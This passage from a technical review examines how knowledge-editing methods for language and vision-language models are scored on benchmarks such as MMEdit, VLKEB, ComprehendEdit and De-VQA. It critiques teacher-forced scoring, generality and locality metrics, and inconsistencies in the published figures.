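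Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions separately on 3,000 QAEdit edits to Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged so that each row changes one condition from the row above. ROME and MEMIT compute a weight change at layers that seem to store the fact, while GRACE and WISE keep edits in added memory modules.

| Conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
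| Conventional scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut at target length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge in place of token accuracy | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers the scores of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowers them more, by 17 to 23 points. Without the instruction, free generation leaves fine-tuning's perfect score unchanged, but letting the model decide when to stop reduces it to 20.2 per cent.

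The edited models tended to keep generating text after giving the right answer. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated the name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as the edit intended, but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Yang and colleagues count both as errors, although the first only repeats a correct answer while the second adds a false claim. Part of the fall therefore comes from edited models failing to stop, which a developer might be able to fix without changing the edit.

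*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison, which applied three recent methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, to 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. UltraEdit scored 89.88 per cent with teacher forcing and 58.50 without it, while AlphaEdit scored 96.16 and 78.00. The unedited model scored 45.74 and 18.10, so a high teacher-forced score partly reflects where the model began. This problem is worse for portability. Gu and colleagues call both measures exact match, but the percentage of 1,000 answers that match exactly must be a multiple of 0.1, and 89.88 is not. The teacher-forced score evidently gives partial credit, so teacher forcing alone does not explain UltraEdit's 31-point gap.

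When a model generates text freely, a person or program has to decide whether the text contains the right answer. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked the common shortcut of searching the text for the target string. In one case, a model had to complete a sentence about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about his career in parliament, then mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the search counted a match. Such false matches became more frequent as the models wrote more.

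Pohl and colleagues also found that the choice of score can change which method looks best. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four methods (86.6 per cent) when scored on whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, but last (31.2 per cent) when scored on teacher-forced token accuracy. A ranking of editing methods based on a single score is therefore somewhat suspect, for images as well as text.

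### Asking about the same fact differently

Even a perfect method of scoring the edited question would not show whether the model has learned a new fact or only to produce certain words after certain others. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by negating the question. In their example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else.

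Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods from the same family as ROME, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The edited models usually still gave the target answer when the sentence was negated. On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave it for 94 to 96 per cent of the plain sentences and 83 to 89 per cent of the negated ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits rely on shortcuts, such as linking the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

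Their description of a total collapse on all four datasets goes too far. On WikiCounterfact, the same model gave the target for only 4 to 8 per cent of negated sentences, against 65 to 78 per cent of plain ones, so it was clearly responding to the negation there. Their main results also omit scores for the unedited model. If the unedited model also completes "is not" with "French", part of the failure is a general weakness with negation that existed before the edit.

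In another test, the edited model judged whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of CounterFact, MEMIT produced the target 93.4 per cent of the time, but the model called the matching statement true in only 37.3 per cent of cases. Most results followed this pattern. In one of the few exceptions, a method scored 74.1 per cent on the true-or-false question on one dataset but only 38.2 per cent on producing the target. This test avoids the problem with negation and gives stronger evidence that a model can produce an answer without judging it true, or judge it true without producing it.

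Gu and colleagues tested edited models with multiple-choice questions that offered the original answer and the edit target, and in some runs a third option for being unsure. They call it "surface compliance" when a model generates the target freely but does not choose it from the list. After RLEdit, the model generated the target in 72.5 per cent of cases and chose it in 41.9 per cent. After UltraEdit, the figures were 58.5 and 37.3 per cent.

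AlphaEdit showed no such gap overall, with the target generated 78.0 per cent of the time and chosen 79.4 per cent, so surface compliance depends on the editing method. The multiple-choice test is also rather noisy, since the unedited model chose the target 33.7 per cent of the time even though its own answer was on the list. The targets were true, so the model may sometimes have recognised a right answer that it had failed to produce. VLKEB's false targets would remove that complication, but a vision-language model can also give the right answer without the right knowledge because it is confused about which entity the photograph shows.

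## Generality: rephrased questions and different images

An edit that worked only for one exact question and photograph would be of little use, because people who ask about the place later will rarely repeat either. Both benchmarks test generality by replacing either the question with a rewording, $x_r$, or the picture with a second one, $i_r$, while keeping the other unchanged.

Huang and colleagues score both against a fixed answer. If we correct the same misprint as in their formula for reliability, the definitions are

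$$\text{text generality} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_r; \theta') = y'_e\}\big], \qquad \text{image generality} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i_r, x_e; \theta') = y'_e\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all edits and their variants. Cheng and colleagues print a different condition for MMEdit. For text it is

$$\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_r; \theta') = f(i_e, x_e; \theta')\},$$

and the image version is analogous. This compares the edited model's answer to the variant with its own answer to the original question, and the edit target does not appear. Suppose the Wichita Falls edit fails completely, and the model still answers "Wichita Falls" to both wordings. The two answers agree, so the failed edit counts as a success.

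Cheng and colleagues cannot have computed their scores with the printed formula. They report a text generality score of 0.00 on questions for the unedited models, which should score well by that formula because a model often gives the same wrong answer to two wordings of a question. A score of zero makes sense only if they compared answers with the edit target, and their text defines exact match as agreement with the labels.

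The software supports this reading, at least for text. Cheng and colleagues released MMEdit with EasyEdit, a package for editing language models. According to *Evaluate*, a page of ZJUNLP's documentation for the package, the text-only evaluator compares the most probable token at each position with the ground truth. A March 2025 note in EasyEdit describes the original evaluation as token-level teacher forcing and says that Yang and colleagues' stricter method has been added. Generality scores are therefore probably inflated in the same way as reliability scores.

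### Generated pictures in MMEdit

Cheng and colleagues give text generality as exact match and token accuracy, but show image generality only in a chart for MiniGPT-4. EasyEdit later listed image scores for four methods on both models. These are the results for MMEdit's questions, in per cent, with exact match before the slash and token accuracy after it:

| Method | BLIP2-OPT, text | BLIP2-OPT, image | MiniGPT-4, text | MiniGPT-4, image |
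|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 49.79 / 50.22 | not listed | 0.3 / 59.99 | not listed |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 46.70 / 49.22 | not listed | 0.00 / 55.69 | not listed |
| KE | 84.23 / 92.22 | 74.60 | 92.64 / 97.28 | 88.60 |
| IKE | 91.59 / 93.93 | 99.79 | 94.40 / 94.89 | 99.95 |
| SERAC | 99.90 / 99.99 | 99.20 | 92.60 / 95.06 | 88.10 |
| MEND | 97.51 / 98.80 | 99.40 | 95.40 / 98.60 | 99.60 |

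Rewording the questions hurt fine-tuning most. On MiniGPT-4, vision-side fine-tuning answered 36.3 per cent of the edited questions fully correctly, but only 0.3 per cent of the reworded ones. IKE lost about eight points on BLIP2-OPT, and more on captions, where its exact match fell from 93.80 to 69.40 per cent even though the new prompt only requested a caption in different words.

IKE's text generality seems to depend heavily on the worked examples in its prompt. Ma and colleagues tested this on MiniGPT-4 with a related method of their own, described below. Given the new fact but no examples from other edits, the model got 75.86 per cent of the edited questions right but only 15.44 per cent of the reworded ones. Adding retrieved examples raised these scores to 95.60 and 91.78 per cent.

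Cheng and colleagues conclude that edits carry over to new images less well than to new wordings. EasyEdit's figures show this for KE and SERAC, but for IKE and MEND the image scores are higher than the text scores on both models. The figures also seem to mix two scoring methods, exact match and token accuracy. On captions, KE's image score for BLIP2-OPT is 1.60, far below the 13.33 per cent of tokens that this model gets right without any edit, so KE's score looks like exact match. MEND's score for the same captions is 93.48, although only 80.00 per cent of its captions match exactly even for the original pictures, so this looks like token accuracy. KE's apparent weakness on images may therefore be partly due to stricter scoring.

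For KE, Cheng and colleagues suggest another cause, that its training takes image locality into account. This would discourage KE from changing answers about other images, including answers it should change.

### Real photographs in VLKEB

On VLKEB, most methods score close to 100 on both tests. Each cell gives text generality, then image generality:

| Method | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
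|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 99.08 / 98.95 | 98.72 / 98.10 | 99.43 / 99.31 | 96.30 / 95.48 | 95.72 / 99.39 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 96.68 / 99.13 | 84.89 / 99.19 | 99.12 / 97.55 | 95.27 / 62.28 | 96.36 / 82.39 |
| KE | 92.40 / 93.34 | 97.89 / 98.11 | 97.59 / 98.65 | 98.70 / 98.26 | 88.37 / 88.62 |
| IKE | 99.40 / 99.56 | 99.68 / 99.98 | 99.66 / 100.0 | 98.85 / 99.01 | 99.93 / 100.0 |
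| SERAC | 95.99 / 96.01 | 97.30 / 99.29 | 99.78 / 99.93 | 95.68 / 97.84 | 97.73 / 98.99 |
| MEND | 98.42 / 98.47 | 98.98 / 99.15 | 99.21 / 99.52 | 99.36 / 97.76 | 98.15 / 94.26 |

Fifty-two of the sixty generality scores are above 95, and scores for different images are higher than scores for rephrased questions in 20 of the 30 pairs. KE's generality scores are low on BLIP2-OPT and mPLUG-Owl2, but they are within about two points of its reliability scores on those models. Most of the edits that failed on the variants had also failed on the original, so the low scores don't really show a failure to generalize.

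The real exceptions come mainly from vision-side fine-tuning. On mPLUG-Owl2, its score fell from 97.24 on the edited photographs to 82.39 on the second photographs. On Qwen-VL, it succeeded on every edited photograph but scored only 62.28 on the second ones. VLKEB probably gives credit for single tokens, so the share of fully correct answers could be even lower.

These are the two models in which the edit changes the vision encoder itself, not the connecting module. Huang and colleagues attribute high image generality to well-trained vision encoders, which handle similar images effectively. That would explain why altering the encoder does damage, because a change that fits the vectors of one photograph may not have the same effect on another. However, they also used a learning rate ten to twenty times higher for these two models than for the others, and more steps. The results therefore can't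 separate the effect of the edit's location from the effect of the higher learning rate and extra steps.

On MiniGPT-4, vision-side fine-tuning had the opposite problem, scoring 99.19 on the second photograph but 84.89 on the reworded question. Training had fitted the picture's vectors to produce the target with one wording of the question, so they may not produce it with another.

### Why the scores differ, and what they show

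MMEdit's generated pictures do not always show the edited content, which could explain why image generality looked weaker on that benchmark. VLKEB avoids this problem but makes the test easier by choosing photographs that CLIP scores as similar. If the vision encoder produces nearly the same vectors for two photographs, an edit that works for one will usually work for the other. The benchmarks also differ in their scoring and kinds of question, so the two papers do not show how much each factor matters.

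IKE and MEND score suspiciously high on MMEdit's generated pictures, between 99.4 and 99.95. Ma and colleagues used the language model Llama-2-7b-chat to sort MMEdit's questions by type, and 1,213 of the 8,439, or about one in seven, ask for a count. The image generator is weak at drawing a stated number of objects, so a model that counted the objects in the picture should have missed a noticeable share of these questions. The most likely explanation is that the edited models give the target answer without relying much on the picture, though nobody seems to have counted how many of the pictures are wrong.

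SERAC and IKE almost inevitably score about the same on image generality as on reliability, because the image test keeps the edited question word for word. SERAC's text-only classifier finds the stored edit whatever the new image shows, and IKE's prompt already contains the answer. In VLKEB, the two scores never differ by more than 0.22 points for either method.

If an editing method made a model answer "Fort Smith" to any question about which city a picture shows, it would score perfectly on reliability, text generality and image generality, but the model could no longer name any other city. A near-perfect generality score rules out an edit that depends on one exact picture or string of words. It shows that the model has learned something about Wichita Falls only if the method also leaves answers about other cities unchanged.

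The formulas vary the question and the picture separately, so neither benchmark tests a new photograph together with a new wording, a combination that would be common in use. Vision-side fine-tuning on MiniGPT-4 handles the new photograph well but often fails with the new wording, and it could score lower on both together than on either alone.

### ComprehendEdit: other questions from the same domain

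Ma and colleagues built ComprehendEdit to test edits on a wider range of questions and on real examples near the edit. They dropped image generality because of flaws in generated pictures but kept text generality, though they complain that machine-made rewordings vary too little. Their results support this complaint. Text generality on MMEdit's questions was 90.15 per cent when their method could draw worked examples from only 1 per cent of the training set, and 90.63 per cent when it could draw from 20 per cent. They attribute the small difference to the relatively simple rewording of the questions.

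The benchmark has 17,932 edits across eight tasks, with 13,450 for training and 4,482 for testing. The table compares it with MMEdit's questions and with VLKEB, which Ma and colleagues cite under its earlier name, KEBench. The counts for the two older benchmarks are approximate because they come from sorting by Llama-2.

| Task | Source | ComprehendEdit | MMEdit | VLKEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | GQA | 2,987 | 1,435 | 27 |
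| Object recognition | GQA | 2,962 | 4,854 | 8,089 |
| Scene information | GQA | 2,854 | 45 | 44 |
| Spatial relationship | VSR | 2,239 | 16 | 1 |
| Text recognition | TextVQA | 2,073 | 8 | 0 |
| Object counting | TallyQA | 2,009 | 1,213 | 0 |
| Object existence | GQA | 1,962 | 845 | 3 |
| Numerical inference | MathVista | 846 | 23 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues took items from existing sets of questions about images, choosing ones that both BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4 had failed, so the edits correct mistakes, as in MMEdit. They also made some training and test sets differ in content. In object recognition, for example, the training set has the 127 most frequent answers and the test set has the other 232, so a method can't succeed by learning the test answers in advance.

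Some of the spatial items may be mislabelled. More than 95 per cent of the failed items had "true" as the right answer. To balance them, Ma and colleagues took about half, replaced the spatial relation in each description with the most similar one according to CLIP, and changed the answer to "false". But if "beneath" were replaced with "under" in a description of an orange beneath a bird, the description would probably still be true and the new label wrong.

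ComprehendEdit's main addition is a pair of indices, computed on other items from the same domain as an edit $s$. Let $W(s)$ be the items that the unedited model got wrong, apart from the edit itself, and $R(s)$ those it got right. If $\theta'_s$ are the weights after the edit, then

$$\text{KGI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y) \in W(s)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i,x;\theta'_s) = y\}\big], \qquad \text{KPI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y) \in R(s)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i,x;\theta'_s) = y\}\big].$$

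The Knowledge Generalization Index (KGI) is the percentage of questions the model got wrong before editing that it gets right afterward. The Knowledge Preservation Index (KPI) is the percentage of questions it got right before editing that it still gets right. By definition, the unedited model has a KGI of 0 and a KPI of 100.

Testing every item after every edit would take too long, so Ma and colleagues test only the four nearest and four farthest items. They use CLIP features to measure distance separately between images and between questions, which gives an image version and a text version of each index. The near items should show local effects and the far items should show wider damage, but the published scores average the two.

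KPI is more informative than KGI, because KGI mostly concerns mistakes unrelated to the edit and can rise even when the edit damages the model. Nearly a quarter of ComprehendEdit's items, those on object existence and spatial relationships, have only two possible answers. If the model got such an item wrong and the edit makes it switch answers for no good reason, KGI goes up.

An edit can badly affect a model's answers to other questions. Ma and colleagues used SERAC to teach BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4 that the bird in a photograph is a parrot, then tested each model on eight other items. BLIP2-OPT began all eight answers with "par", even when asked how many cats were on a couch. MiniGPT-4 did so once, when asked how many birds there were. It also called a gorilla a "monilla", which looks like an effect of teacher forcing. The model would have predicted the start of "monkey", then been given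 the start of "gorilla" and completed that word.

### How the new indices change the ranking

Ma and colleagues publish exact figures only for their own method, Hierarchical In-Context Editing (HICE), on MMEdit's questions with MiniGPT-4. HICE works like IKE but filters inputs first. A classifier decides from the question alone whether an input belongs to the benchmark's domain. If it does, the model gets the new fact with 16 worked examples. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual. HICE scored 93.16 for reliability and 90.39 for text generality. It scored 13.90 on the image version of KGI and 7.06 on the text version. On the two versions of KPI, it scored 8.80 and 46.34, meaning that about nine in ten right answers were lost after an edit on the first and more than half on the second. This test used only the nearest and farthest items.

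The other methods' results appear only in charts. On MMEdit's questions, the four indices range from 0 to 16 for BLIP2-OPT and from 0 to 25 for MiniGPT-4, and on ComprehendEdit they range from 0 to 40. If those ranges include every result, no method preserved half of the right answers. The upper limit of 25 is hard to reconcile with HICE's 46.34, though the charts use more neighbours. Ma and colleagues' tables also omit the unedited models, so readers cannot check that the right answers score 100 before an edit. The size of the losses is therefore uncertain.

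The methods rank differently on the two new indices than on the older benchmarks. IKE, which is at or near the top for reliability on both older benchmarks, does poorly on both indices. Fine-tuning does poorly on KGI. MEND is also limited on KGI, but it preserves far more right answers on ComprehendEdit than on MMEdit's questions. Ma and colleagues explain that ComprehendEdit draws on several sources, so the other items resemble the edit less. HICE ranks first, although its reliability on MiniGPT-4 is lower than the 96 to 100 per cent exact match that Cheng and colleagues reported for MEND, SERAC and IKE. Ma and colleagues designed the indices alongside HICE, so this ranking needs independent confirmation.

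HICE has a low KPI because its classifier learns to separate the benchmark's questions from those used to test locality, without taking the particular edit into account. After the parrot edit, the classifier still treats a question about a gorilla as a benchmark question, so the model receives the new fact about the parrot along with that question.

HICE also has a similarity threshold that controls how readily it applies an edit. The method stores some unrelated questions that are difficult for its classifier, and the original model answers any input that is similar enough to one of them. When Ma and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90, HICE applied the edit to more inputs, both related and unrelated. Text generality therefore rose from 86.38 to 92.26 per cent, but the share of unchanged answers to unrelated picture questions fell from 93.62 to 57.82 per cent.

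## Locality: whether other answers stay the same

Locality is the criterion meant to catch a method that makes a model answer "Fort Smith" to every question about a city. After each edit, the tester asks questions outside the edit scope and compares the answers with the ones the model gave before:

$$\text{text locality} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x_l; \theta') = f(x_l; \theta)\}\big], \qquad \text{image locality} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i_l, x_l; \theta') = f(i_l, x_l; \theta)\}\big].$$

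In the text version, $x_l$ is a question without a picture, such as when season 4 of *Prison Break* came out. In the image version, $x_l$ comes with an unrelated picture $i_l$.

The right answer appears in neither formula. If the unedited model gives the wrong date for *Prison Break* and the edited model repeats it, the edit passes. If the edit happened to correct the date, it would fail. The unedited baseline is 100 by definition, however little the model knows, and a score of 90 means that a tenth of the answers changed, not that a tenth got worse. (Ma and colleagues' preservation index, by contrast, counts only answers that were right to begin with.)

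The score also misses changes in probability that don't alter the model's top answer. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the share of cases in which the model's top choice stays the same. If the probability of the old answer falls from 90 to 40 per cent but is still the highest, the score does not change.

### How the choice of questions sets the score

These are Huang and colleagues' results for single edits on VLKEB, with text locality before the slash and image locality after it:

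| Method | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 71.10 / 19.90 | 90.17 / 35.39 | 86.34 / 29.24 | 72.80 / 37.23 | 71.42 / 34.31 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.99 / 5.30 | 99.99 / 20.26 | 99.99 / 18.79 | 100.0 / 14.14 | 99.99 / 50.14 |
| KE | 64.13 / 12.22 | 75.47 / 16.14 | 77.36 / 15.25 | 72.09 / 52.63 | 55.80 / 21.07 |
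| IKE | 70.11 / 10.26 | 59.25 / 9.73 | 68.65 / 14.25 | 57.97 / 10.48 | 64.88 / 16.59 |
| SERAC | 100.0 / 2.40 | 99.93 / 4.54 | 99.98 / 1.91 | 99.85 / 0.81 | 99.97 / 1.32 |
| MEND | 99.34 / 89.05 | 99.46 / 92.67 | 99.36 / 90.14 | 97.75 / 78.65 | 99.56 / 90.47 |

SERAC has nearly the best text locality and the worst image locality on every model. Its classifier compares only text. A text locality question, such as a search-engine query about a television series, is worded very differently from an edit question like "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?", so the original model answers it. Huang and colleagues explain that VLKEB's image locality questions are worded much like the edits, so the classifier sends them to the counterfactual model, which gives different answers.

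Similar wording can't be the whole explanation, because SERAC scored only 2.91 with BLIP2-OPT and 5.52 with MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's random OK-VQA items. Cheng and colleagues point out that SERAC has no constraint on image locality. Its classifier may have learned only to distinguish questions about pictures from search-engine queries. If so, it would treat nearly every picture question as part of the edit. HICE's classifier has much the same fault.

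MEND scores well on this test because it is trained for it. In the version for vision-language models, the unrelated inputs in the locality loss include pictures with questions. The high scores therefore show that MEND preserves answers to the kind of question it was trained on, but a different test is needed to show whether it preserves answers to other kinds.

KE's results are harder to explain. With the same two models, it scored 52.48 and 73.76 for image locality on MMEdit's questions but 12.22 and 16.14 on VLKEB's. Huang and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to the lack of a locality constraint in training, while Cheng and colleagues write that KE's training takes image locality into account. If both descriptions are accurate, the two teams tested different versions of KE, so the drop does not show that VLKEB's questions are harder.

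VLKEB's image items are meant to be harder than MMEdit's, but not every method scored lower on them. Fine-tuning the last language layer of BLIP2-OPT gave an image locality score of 3.06 in MMEdit and 19.90 in VLKEB. The training settings also differ, so the higher score doesn't show that VLKEB's items are easier.

Vision-side fine-tuning gets a perfect text score because it changes only the vision encoder or the connecting module, and a question without a picture never passes through either. Every picture does pass through the altered part, so a change that makes one photograph of Wichita Falls produce "Fort Smith" also shifts the vectors of other photographs. On four of the five models, all except mPLUG-Owl2, image locality is lower after vision-side fine-tuning than after language-side fine-tuning.

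IKE includes the new fact in its prompt even when the question is unrelated. This changes between 30 and 42 per cent of the answers to unrelated text questions, and more than 80 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions with pictures. Huang and colleagues attribute the picture result to the new, false fact misleading the model.

### De-VQA: recombining questions and pictures

In both benchmarks, an unrelated test item has a different question and a different picture from the edit. A model that had linked "Fort Smith" to the question, whatever the picture, could still pass many of these items. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces De-VQA, a test that separates these two differences by building new inputs around each edit from an existing benchmark.

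In one example, an edit teaches the model that a boy in a photograph is wearing black shoes. When asked "What color are the shoes of this boy?" about a picture of yellow shoes, the edited model still answers "Black". It gives the same answer with no picture at all.

For each edit, De-VQA collects four questions: the edited one, a similar one from the same dataset, an unrelated one that belongs to a picture, and an unrelated text-only one. The first three bring their own pictures, and the absence of a picture is the fourth option. IKE's retrieval program finds the similar question, skipping any whose own answer is the edit target. Crossing the four questions with the four picture options gives 16 inputs:

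| | Edited picture | Similar question's picture | Unrelated picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | reliability | **similar image** | **mismatched image** | **no image** |
| Similar question | **similar image** | **similar image** | not tested | **no image** |
| Unrelated picture question | **mismatched image** | not tested | image locality | not tested |
| Unrelated text question | not tested | not tested | not tested | text locality |

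The seven combinations in bold are new. Han and colleagues sort them into random-image, no-image and consistent-image locality. An input passes if the edited model gives any answer other than the edit target:

$$\mathbb{1}\{f(i, x; \theta') \neq y'_e\}.$$

The "similar" picture is simply the one that accompanies the similar question, so it need not look like the edited picture.

### Old methods on the new combinations

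The table gives percentage results on MMEdit's questions, with BLIP2-OPT before the slash and MiniGPT-4 after it. LiveEdit adds small expert modules and picks among them for each input. T-Patcher adds a few neurons to the model's last layer for each edit. LTE trains the model to follow edits written into its prompt, and has results only for BLIP2-OPT. The last column shows results for MEND with an extra loss that Han and colleagues devised.

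| Input | MEND | LiveEdit | T-Patcher | LTE | MEND with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99.9 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 85.5 / 19.8 | 100 | 98.5 / 99.4 |
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 7.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 38.5 / 54.1 | 32.3 | 48.5 / 62.0 |
| Unrelated question, edited picture | 68.7 / 74.0 | 68.5 / 65.7 | 10.5 / 59.3 | 28.9 | 69.5 / 68.4 |
| Edited question, no picture | 4.0 / 8.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 22.3 / 43.1 | 29.5 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
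| Similar question, no picture | 18.5 / 23.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 38.2 | 76.9 | 60.0 / 88.0 |
| Edited question, similar picture | 6.0 / 1.0 | 11.4 / 11.6 | 18.2 / 43.0 | 21.3 | 25.0 / 52.0 |
| Similar question, edited picture | 1.5 / 2.5 | 26.3 / 61.8 | 28.5 / 59.8 | 29.4 | 36.5 / 64.5 |
| Similar question, its own picture | 58.7 / 82.8 | 8.6 / 11.6 | 58.2 / 63.0 | 61.3 | 76.4 / 81.4 |

After a MEND edit, MiniGPT-4 gives the edit target 97 per cent of the time when the edited question is paired with an unrelated picture, and 91.5 per cent of the time when there is no picture. MEND had previously seemed to be the one method that combined successful edits with good locality. Locality suffers much less when the question is changed and the picture is kept, which suggests that the edit ties the target mainly to the question's wording.

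SERAC does badly for the reason already given. On BLIP2-OPT, it avoids giving the edit's target answer for only 5.9 per cent of the edited questions when they are paired with an unrelated picture, and for only 0.4 per cent of similar questions paired with their own pictures.

In Han and colleagues' tests on VLKEB, one method's score varied widely with the choice of test items. After MEND edits to BLIP2-OPT, 98.4 per cent of the answers to unrelated text questions stayed the same, as did 75.2 per cent of the answers to VLKEB's own image items. On the similar question with its own picture, the model avoided the edit's false target answer only 43.1 per cent of the time. An unedited model should almost never give that answer, so not much more than 43 per cent of the answers can have stayed the same.

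Han and colleagues also test a model that the main text calls Qwen-2.5-VL. Their citation and the names of the edited layers belong to the older Qwen-VL, so these results do not cover a newer model. The scores are averages over edits to different parts of the network. Without the added loss, the model avoided the target answer for 19.5 per cent of mismatched-image inputs and 9.9 per cent of similar-image inputs. Adding the loss raised these figures to 50.5 and 51.5 per cent, but lowered average success on the edit and its variants from 94.7 to 90.8 per cent. The gains are about 31 and 42 percentage points, although the table that reports these scores lists both as 15.

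Several other figures should be treated with caution. On MMEdit's questions, every score for MEND and its variants on five of the seven combinations is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 edits rather than the full 2,093. HICE scores 49.40 on all seven combinations and both models, which seven separate tests would be unlikely to produce. With LEMoE, BLIP2-OPT gives the target answer for only 23.5 per cent of the edited inputs, yet supposedly always gives it when the picture is removed or replaced.

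The no-picture results on VLKEB have a more basic problem. Han and colleagues tested a version of MEND that changes only the vision side, which cannot affect an answer given without a picture. But it scored 64.8 per cent on BLIP2-OPT and 48.4 per cent on MiniGPT-4 for similar questions without a picture. If these scores are taken literally, the unedited language models would be guessing VLKEB's false names a third to a half of the time. Either some picture was present or the score measures something else. The main finding does not depend on these figures, because the edited question with an unrelated picture produces the target on both datasets.

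### Transient blindness

Han and colleagues call this failure "transient blindness". The edited model overfits to questions that resemble the edit and makes too little use of the picture when answering them. The blindness is partial, since the model answers many other questions about pictures as it did before. The word "transient" is less apt, because all the tests follow a single edit and none measures whether the effect wears off.

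To find the cause, they trace which input tokens contribute most to an answer. The trace starts from the last token in the final layer, whose vector $h$ determines the next word. That vector is a sum of three parts: the token's own vector from the layer below, $h'$; the output of the feed-forward block, $m$; and the output of attention, $a$, which brings in information from other tokens. The contribution of attention is

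$$\frac{\lVert h - a\rVert}{\lVert h - h'\rVert + \lVert h - m\rVert + \lVert h - a\rVert} + \cos(h, a).$$

When this exceeds a threshold, the program adds the tokens with the highest attention scores to its list, then repeats the step for each of them. Finally, for each layer, it divides the total score of the image tokens on the list by that of the text tokens.

A MEND edit clearly lowers this ratio in the top layers, which it changes, from about layer 29 up. Below layer 20 the ratio barely changes, as expected, because editing the top layers doesn't affect what the lower layers compute. Information from the picture still reaches the upper layers, but the edited weights use it less.

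The evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The first term of the printed formula grows as $a$ moves away from $h$, although Han and colleagues describe it as a measure of closeness. They check the method by masking all tokens that the trace marks as unimportant. Doing this in the top four layers preserves 87 to 95 per cent of performance, but they do not report a comparison with masking random tokens. By those layers, much of the relevant information may already have moved into the last token, so masking almost any of the other tokens might do little harm.

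Han and colleagues also measure how far an edit shifts the model's output distribution at image tokens compared with text tokens. For similar-image inputs on BLIP2-OPT, the ratio is 0.025 after a MEND edit, so outputs shift about one-fortieth as much at image positions as at text positions. They treat this imbalance as the source of the blindness. However, a good edit could equally produce little change at image positions if the model was already processing the picture correctly. The model's behaviour with swapped pictures is better evidence than either measurement that it makes too little use of the image.

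### The added loss

The remedy gives MEND more kinds of input to leave alone. Han and colleagues add a penalty for any change in the model's probabilities on three of De-VQA's own combinations: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question without a picture, and the similar question with its own picture. The full loss is

$$0.1\,L_e + L_{loc} + L^{M}_{loc},$$

where $L_e$ and $L_{loc}$ are MEND's usual two losses and $L^{M}_{loc}$ is the new penalty.

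They report that this improves locality by 17 per cent on average. The figure matches the average gain over plain MEND in percentage points across two models and two datasets. For each model and dataset, locality is the mean of nine scores, covering the seven new combinations plus ordinary text and image locality. The largest gain is for MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's questions, where the mean rises from 43.7 to 73.4. For BLIP2-OPT on VLKEB, it rises from 55.1 to 65.7. Reliability falls by less than four points in each case.

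Improvement on three of the tested combinations is unsurprising, because training used them. More impressively, the edited question with a similar picture also improved in all four settings, by 9 to 51 points, although the training loss never uses that combination. The average hides a drop in ordinary image locality, which fell in all four settings, by 3 to 20 points, in the most detailed results. Another of the paper's tables gives higher figures for MiniGPT-4, so the size of the drop is uncertain for that model.

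### Where generality ends and locality begins

De-VQA's rule for passing differs from ordinary locality because an answer can change and still pass. If the unedited model correctly calls the yellow shoes yellow and the edited model calls them green, the new answer passes because it isn't "black". The "monilla" that MiniGPT-4 produced for a gorilla after the parrot edit would also pass, as would every answer from a model that produced only nonsense.

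A failed edit passes nearly every locality test, because a model that hasn't learned the target answer is unlikely to give it to other questions. T-Patcher scores fairly well on De-VQA with MiniGPT-4, which Han and colleagues attribute to its small changes to the model, but only 19.8 per cent of its edits worked there. De-VQA scores are therefore comparable only between methods whose edits succeed about equally often.

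The rule can also fail a correct answer. For example, the question "What color are the shoes of this boy?" can be paired with the edited photograph instead of the picture of yellow shoes. Under the edit, the shoes in that photograph are black, so "black" is correct, and MMEdit or VLKEB would count the same input towards text generality. De-VQA counts it as a failure of locality. The filter that removes questions answered by the target checks the similar question only with its own picture, so it misses this case.

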